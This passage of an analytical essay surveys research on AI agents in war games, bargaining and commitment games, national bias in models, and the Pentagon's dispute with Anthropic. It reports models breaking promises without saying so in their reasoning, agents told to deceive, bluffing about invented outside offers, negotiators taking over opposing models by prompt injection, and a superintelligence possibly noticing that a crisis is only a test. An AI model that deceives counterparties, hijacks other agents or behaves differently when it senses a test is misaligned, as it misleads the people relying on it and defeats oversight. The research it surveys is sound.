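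It is much harder to infer how often superintelligences would escalate. The same present-day model can look peaceful or ruthless depending on the scoring, the list of options or the language, so these experiments do not measure a fixed preference that would carry over to a more capable system. A superintelligence might have much more stable aims, which could make it safer or more dangerous. It might find a settlement that the models missed, or a way to disarm its rival that researchers had not listed as an option. It would also be more likely to notice that a crisis was only a test. Researchers are already studying this problem in present models, as in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026).

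National loyalty in these experiments was only a role in a prompt. The same model could lead either state, and in some games it led both. No state had trained these models to serve it, and the destruction of their side would not have affected them. A government would presumably train and test its own system for years before relying on it in a crisis. That might remove the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found, but training a system to win simulated wars could also make it more like the models in Payne's games.

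The models also could not read each other's code or build an enforcer for their agreements, so their wars do not show what they would have done with better ways to make a deal.

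## Experiments: AI agents that bargain and bind themselves

The models in Payne's games could threaten and attack, but they had no way to enforce a deal. Other researchers have given AI agents contracts or mediators, or let them read each other's code. These are small versions of tools that could, in theory, let superintelligences settle their disputes.

### Promises without enforcement

Without such tools, current models mostly act selfishly. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. One was a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the weapons game described earlier. When the models played once and could not bind themselves, they all consistently defected, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned at length first.

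Letting players announce their plans does not make those plans reliable. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told nine models what they and the other players had publicly promised to do, then let each model choose in private. The models broke their promises in 56.6 per cent of cases, and most models usually did so without mentioning it in their reasoning. The figure probably overstates how often models would break promises they made themselves, because the researchers wrote the promises and tried every possible combination, including some where breaking a promise harmed nobody.

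How often a model breaks its word also depends on the game. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured this over ten rounds of several games.

| Game | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diners split a bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| A bar is pleasant only if fewer than half the players go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Players share a lake that collapses if they catch too many fish | 74% | 54% | 10% |
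| One player must bear a cost or everyone suffers | 29% | 62% | 66% |

No model was the most trustworthy in all four games, so a state could not judge how trustworthy its rival's system would be in one kind of dispute by how well it had kept promises in another. In a further game, where players contributed to a common fund, GPT broke 97 per cent of its commitments in the first round and 5 per cent in the last. This may be because it contributed more, or only because it stopped promising to.

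### Contracts that the game enforces

Tewolde and colleagues then added ways to cooperate, of which contracts and mediators were the most effective. In the weapons game, for example, a contract might require any player that deploys to pay the other 2. Deploying against a player that holds back would then yield 1 instead of 3, so holding back would be better whatever the other player did. A mediator is a third party that acts for any player that delegates its decision, following a plan that everyone can read. The models mostly explained their choices by self-interest, and cooperation became more common when successful models displaced unsuccessful ones. This is encouraging for rival states because their systems would have no reason to be generous to each other.

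These models chose among contracts of a fixed kind. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), language models negotiate the terms in conversation. Two players, Red and Blue, try to cross a board of 16 squares from corner to opposite corner. Each step uses up a chip of the square's colour, and each player starts with only chips of its own colour and two green chips for neutral squares. A player that reaches the far corner gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and one that doesn't gets nothing. The players can promise to use their own chips for each other's later steps. As in Powell's account of war, one side may have to help now and hope that the other keeps its promise later.

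Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. Without contracts, players failed to make 32 per cent of the chip transfers they had promised, sometimes because they had run out. The failure rate ranged from 1 per cent for Haiku to 94 per cent for the smaller of two Qwen models.

With contracts, the players could negotiate for up to eight turns before the first move. In one version, a separate judge model turned their agreement into a list of squares and which player would supply the chips for each. Once both players accepted the list, the game moved the chips automatically, and a player that did not have the chips it owed scored zero. In another version, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the whole negotiation on each turn to decide whether the contract covered the move.

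| Contract | Both players arrive, on boards where neither can do so alone |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| List that the game carries out | 79% |
| Ordinary language, read by a judge | 46% |

Over all boards, the list raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On the boards in the table, the ordinary-language contract did worse than no contract. Each player needed help with two squares, and both kinds of contract covered only about 1.3 of them, so the players still had to trade. But those with ordinary-language contracts proposed only half as many trades and usually refused offers on the grounds that they already had a contract. States write their treaties in ordinary language too, and an incomplete treaty might similarly make them less willing to negotiate over what it leaves out.

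On half the boards, Red could finish alone and Blue could not. Suppose Red would get 70 points alone, and Blue needs one red chip. If Red only supplies that chip, Red ends with 65 points and Blue with 75. But if Red also switches to a route where Blue supplies the chips for two of Red's steps, Red gets 75 and Blue 65, and both do better than with no deal. Without contracts, no model ever reached an outcome on these boards that left both players better off than no deal. The enforced list raised Blue's average score by 68 per cent but made no significant difference to Red's. Red was like a state that could do well without a settlement, and such a state would expect its negotiator to get something for agreeing to one.

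A third kind of contract let players promise each other up to 20 of their final points. These contracts were much less equal. On 39 per cent of the boards where Red was stronger, only one player was due any points from the other, and Red gained 7.4 points on average when it made Blue a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The models therefore used bargaining power here that they had mostly wasted in another form of contract. Every model except GPT-4.1 played each board only once per contract type, so the differences between individual models are less certain than the averages.

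### Learning to commit

Agents can also learn to use commitments by trial and error. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, trained simple agents, not language models, in games with three stages. Each agent first proposes an action for itself, then sees both proposals and decides whether to commit to them. If both commit, the game carries out the proposals. Otherwise, each agent acts as it likes. This lets each agent commit on the condition that the other does too, without either showing its code.

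In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. When they had no joint commitment, they learned never to cooperate. They refused to commit when the other side proposed to defect, so an aggressive opponent could not exploit them. Agents that learned separately without commitments ended up defecting, and so did agents that could offer each other payments. Payments had worked well for Tewolde and colleagues' language models but failed here, perhaps because these agents had to discover a useful contract by themselves.

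Another game resembles a dispute over something indivisible. If one agent takes the prize while the other yields, the taker gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both take or both yield, neither gains anything. No agreement about a single round can benefit both. When Zhu and colleagues let agents commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round.

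Zhu and colleagues helped the agents find such deals. In one version, training penalised proposals that left any agent worse off than acting independently. The agents also practised against each other many times, and early mistakes only lowered their reward in a simulation. Rival states would be unlikely to train their systems together, and they could not learn from a long series of real wars.

### Reading each other's programs

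Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can use the transparency that program equilibrium requires. They first had models read 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing names, and 84 per cent of the time when they replaced every name with a meaningless string.

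As in the earlier sabotage example, an error rate of 12 to 16 per cent might be good enough for a state that expects war to be ruinous, but not for one that expects to win with few losses. The test was easier than a real inspection, because nobody had written these programs to mislead the models that read them. The models also made more mistakes with programs that used randomness, which is a problem because lotteries and some of the theoretical programs need it.

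In the second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code when play began, and after every ten-round game each model could study the other's program and rewrite its own. Some models had instructions to avoid deception, some to deceive where it helped, and some only to maximise their score. Those with instructions to deceive attempted exploitation most often, but did not do much better than their opponents.

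This is weaker support for program equilibrium than it first appears. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the models soon stopped writing programs that analysed the opponent's code and turned to simple strategies that repay cooperation with cooperation. Those strategies can work even if players can't read each other's code, because the players meet again. Cooperation was also not the only stable result, since when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated competition between the three types, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could end up dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the pure score-maximisers displaced both.

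An agent can also be at a disadvantage if others can easily predict what it will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Kovarik and colleagues on players that can give up some of their payoff to simulate each other. Simulation helps when distrust is the only obstacle to cooperation, but it can leave players worse off by making new threats possible.

### How AI negotiators divide the gains

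AI agents nearly always reach a deal in ordinary commercial bargaining. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. They reached a deal in 98.9 per cent of the negotiations. The remaining 1.1 per cent would still be worrying if a failed negotiation between states meant war. If each dispute had an independent 1.1 per cent chance of failure, 50 disputes would carry about a 42 per cent chance of at least one war.

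The deals also took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational players. The delay wasted 21 to 34 per cent of the possible gains, depending on the penalty for each round of waiting. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest models never accepted such contracts.

Whether the buyer or the seller got more of the gains depended on which company made the model. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers got 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model did worst as a seller when it faced the other companies' best models, so a more capable system does not always get the better deal.

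The instructions mattered even more. Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each was, as a number, and these numbers accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that their design could explain. Someone who delegates to an AI agent can choose its number regardless of how much they would actually be harmed by delay. A state could therefore make its system a tougher bargainer by making it more patient than its government, much as a population might choose a biased leader to get a better deal.

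Liang and Xu cite studies in which human negotiators, like AI agents, agreed often and with little delay, though another study they cite found AI agents more inclined to agree than people. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers, while people made concessions out of a sense of fairness. Total gains could be similar even when they behaved quite differently.

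In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people consistently settled at $230,000, the middle of the range that both sides could accept. Small OpenAI models playing the buyer all fixed on $225,000, the lowest price the seller could take. Model sellers often revealed that price early, against their instructions, which may be how the buyers knew it. One of the models invented a better outside offer in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for people. A system that leaks its secrets and bluffs about its alternatives would be a poor choice for talks where each side needs to know the other's real strength.

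In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 people write instructions for GPT-4o-mini agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents. Friendly agents reached more deals but got less from each one. Some agents also succeeded with prompt injection, which means inserting text into the conversation that takes control of the other model. Human diplomats do not have this weakness, but two states that let their AI systems negotiate would each have to worry that the other side's messages could take control of its system.

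A state might not notice that its system was losing. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, who could not intervene. In the market whose deals were honored, all the agents ran on Opus 4.5 and struck 186 deals. In two of three parallel test markets, some people had the weaker Haiku 4.5 instead. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. Liang and Xu's instructions may have had more effect because they gave a precise level of patience that the other side also knew.

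### Reasoning about commitments

All these games gave the agents a ready-made way to commit, but superintelligences might have to work out for themselves which commitments are wise. In its April 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk says that models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material, though they helped with some tasks. The Center calls this evidence anecdotal and gives no scores. Later models may do better. The Center planned to test whether models endorse commitments that would rule out such improvements later, and to benchmark how well models can do research on the subject.

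Researchers have tested, more narrowly, whether a model can follow a surrogate goal it is given. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* uses 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a model's user. A second version of each scenario replaces the harmful threat with a harmless one that costs the threatener the same, such as burning their own money. A model that follows the surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often.

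Simply explaining the idea to the models worked badly. Training them further worked much better, and so did splitting the task into three steps. The model first decides whether the threat is a surrogate one, then translates it into the ordinary threat it replaces, and finally responds to the translation. Because it does not see the original threat in this last step, it cannot dismiss the threat as harmless, as Oesterheld and Conitzer's commissions might. The three-step method also interfered least with the models' other behaviour.

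The experiment used old models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Before the researchers adjusted the instructions, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The experiment also did not test whether a rival would believe in the surrogate goal and threaten it instead.

### Who enforces the deal

In the experiments with binding agreements, the researchers provided the enforcement. Wyse and colleagues' game transferred the chips, Zhu and colleagues' game carried out the joint plan, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran exactly the programs that the models had submitted. The players never had to consider whether the enforcer was honest or whether the code they had read was the code that would run. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that commitment through open code becomes difficult when others cannot inspect all of it, or when its owner can change it after the inspection.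 Rival states would be able to hide code and to change it after inspection, and they would often have a motive to do so.

The experiments therefore provide some evidence that self-interested AI agents would use a trustworthy enforcer if they had one, but almost none about whether two rivals could build one. Most of the games also involved no secrets, and in Wyse and colleagues' game each model played only against a copy of itself, whereas rival states would probably train their systems separately.

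The penalties were also unrealistically easy to impose. Wyse and colleagues' game could reduce a player's score to zero, and no player in these games could fight back. In reality, an enforcer that tried to take everything from a nuclear-armed state would be starting a war.

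## Observation: whose side present AI models take

The models in these experiments took whichever side the researchers assigned them. To test whether models also favour a country without being told to, researchers have mostly swapped country names in otherwise identical prompts and checked whether the answers change.

A model can favour a country for different reasons. Suppose a Chinese official asks an American model how to negotiate with the United States over the seabed. The model may give honest advice based on American ideas of fairness it absorbed from its training text. It may defer to its user and help the official get as much as possible. Or it may have the goal of advancing the United States and deliberately give the official bad advice. Only a model with such a goal would be loyal in the sense that matters here. A deferential model serves whoever instructs it, including someone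 who has stolen a copy.

### Whether models favour their developer's country

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far. The researchers asked 12 American and 12 Chinese models for help with changing who holds power, for example by winning a licence that a competitor now has. The model's standing instructions gave the user's country, and the request gave the nationality of the person or group it would affect. The researchers then swapped the two countries. A model that favoured its developer's country should refuse less often when that country's side would gain power.

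For every type of request, American and Chinese models were, on average, biased in the same direction, and the developer's country had no detectable effect on the bias. Both groups were somewhat biased against the United States when someone had to lose power. The odds of a refusal were 16 per cent lower when a foreigner wanted to take power from an American target than when an American wanted to take it from a foreign one. When nobody had to lose power, the models slightly favoured American users. They had no overall bias for or against China, but they were more reluctant to help Chinese users take power from China's allies and from neutral countries.

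All these effects are small. The models refused about 24 per cent of requests to take power from someone else. Refusal rates differed by less than two percentage points in the main comparison between the American and Chinese sides. With only 12 models in each group, the study could have missed a slight preference for the developer's country, but probably not a strong one.

The requests were mostly about things like careers, markets and status, though, and a model that helps a Chinese businesswoman compete with an American might still take the American government's side in a war. Martorell and colleagues also turned off the models' ability to reason before answering, which a model might need to pursue a hidden goal.

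The models did not side with other AIs either. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, their odds of refusing a request to shift power roughly doubled. This slightly eases the worry that two disloyal systems would conspire, although a chatbot's first reply to a stranger is very different from a secret negotiation.

### Whether models favour the user's country

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model takes the side of its user's country. Seven models with publicly available weights analysed imaginary war crimes and other violations of international law. The user claimed to be a law student from either the aggressor's country or the victim's. Another language model, which was not told who had asked, then compared the two answers.

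The models scored between 0.03 and 0.12 on a scale from −1 (every answer moved away from the user's country) to 1 (every answer moved towards it). Only the highest score, from the larger of two Qwen3.5 models made by the Chinese company Alibaba, was statistically significant. That model's answers moved towards the user's country in 21 per cent of comparisons and away from it in 9 per cent.

In the main part of the study, Abboud and colleagues swapped the aggressor and the victim. All seven models treated real rivals less evenly than invented countries. Across the models, the United States was favoured over China in 154 comparisons and China over the United States in 48. But Claude, an American model, judged the comparisons. In a sample of about 30 comparisons in which one country was favoured, that country was China 21 per cent of the time when the judge could see the countries' names and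 46 per cent when it could not. Much of the apparent preference for the United States may therefore have come from the judge, although hiding the names also removes information that a judge could properly use.

Explicit instructions have a much larger effect than the user's nationality. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave four older models an American and a Chinese view of the same historical dispute and asked them to choose the correct one, or to call both right or both wrong. In a second version, they told the model that it was a Chinese patriot and should answer from the Chinese perspective.

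| Model | Developer's country | Chose the American view | Chose the Chinese view | Chose the Chinese view as a "Chinese patriot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 81% | 19% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 29% | 24% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | China | 31% | 21% | 93% |
| GigaChat-Max | Russia | 71% | 14% | 100% |

These figures come from only 14 disputes, each repeated three times. Without the extra instruction, the Chinese model chose the American view more often than the Chinese one, and the Russian model chose the American view over the Soviet one in 64 per cent of its answers about disputes between those two countries. A short instruction moved all four models to China's side. A state could get this kind of loyalty with such an instruction, and so could an enemy with access to the same model. The same applies to the nuclear advice that changed with the state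 being advised, since every model advised all the states.

### American values in Chinese models

Models can also share a country's values without taking its side. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys that people in both countries had answered. The first has 36 statements about morality, including one on whether children should learn to be loyal to their country. The second asks whether 19 actions, such as divorce and euthanasia, can be justified. The study compared the models' answers with those of about 1,000 people on the first survey and 5,000 on the second.

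All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. This lean was about a tenth smaller in the Chinese models on the second survey, and not significantly different on the first. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling a model that it was from China, reduced the lean only slightly. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports a similar lean in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On the survey of morality, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of other Chinese people, but Haslett and colleagues found that every model leaned further towards Americans than those average answers did.

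The training text is a likely cause, since models from both countries learn from much of the same material. Shared values do not prevent a model from serving China, just as people who agree about divorce can fight for different countries. Shared values might even make bargaining easier, because two systems that learned about fairness from the same texts might be more likely to choose the same rule for dividing the seabed and so avoid the clash between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

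### What developers add

Developers can also introduce favouritism during post-training, when they turn a system that predicts text into an assistant. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven small models before and after this stage. They asked each model which of two countries had acted more justifiably in incidents such as the shooting down of a military aircraft. Post-training moved the answers of six models towards the developer's side. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved in its favour.

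The largest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which was close to neutral before post-training and favoured China by about 18 to 1 afterwards. The other three Chinese models ended up near neutral or slightly against China. The result of six out of seven could also be chance, since one at least as lopsided, in either direction, would occur about one time in eight if post-training moved models at random. These results are compatible with PowerBench, because Bladon and Bent measured how far post-training moved each model, while PowerBench measured where finished models stood on a different task.

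*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that some of this favouritism is deliberate. On questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, Chinese models gave answers closer to Beijing's position in English than in Chinese, as if their developers had foreign readers in mind. The evidence is thin, because although DeepSeek's model passed five of ten questions in Chinese and one in English, the difference for Qwen and Kimi was a single question.

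A state therefore can't rely on a system being loyal just because its developer is domestic. Training could probably make a system's verdicts favour the state, as Qwen 2.5's did for China. None of these studies tests whether training could also give a system a lasting goal of advancing that state's interests. To find out, researchers would have to let a model act over a long period and see whether it kept working for its state when its user wanted something else.

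### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments intervene in how models are built, exported and used, rather than relying on the models' own leanings. China requires its developers to build socialist values into their models, according to Haslett and colleagues, though the survey results suggest this has had limited effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), the US Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two advanced models from the American company Anthropic in June 2026, and the government lifted them at the end of the month. The most revealing dispute has been between Anthropic and the Pentagon, over who decides how the American military may use Claude.

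American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

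On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

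Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it switch suppliers. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. Thayer (2026) supports the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may turn down the government's business, but that it creates uncertainty in military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of a system the armed forces depend on.

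Two courts, applying different laws, have reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon's risk assessment had relied on Anthropic having backdoor access to models already in military use, but both sides now accept that it has none. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. The judge found that hard to reconcile with the Pentagon continuing to negotiate a contract with Anthropic immediately after blacklisting it.

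On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's other designation. The majority accepted that Anthropic's influence over its models was a security risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that both judges in the majority had stressed at the hearing in May that such models are unpredictable. The fact that nobody fully understands these models helped Anthropic in California, because it is equally true of its competitors' products, but helped the government in Washington, because it made a possible failure harder to rule out.

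Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, and the September ruling stood. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal the California ruling.

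The argument about surveillance is partly about whether a system should be loyal to the government or to the population. A system loyal to the government would carry out any surveillance the government ordered, while one loyal to the population might refuse some of it even if it was legal. The developer, which trains the system, may also have its own aims. If the Pentagon cannot be sure what an American company's model will do, a rival state trying to verify a treaty would find it even harder to be sure.

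Anthropic's restrictions would also have done little to reassure a rival. They existed only in a contract, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. Patell and Guest make a more ambitious proposal, in which the model itself would refuse to help trample another state. That would reassure a rival more, if the rival could verify it. But the Pentagon would have more reason to object to that rule than to Anthropic's terms, because no official could set it aside in a crisis.
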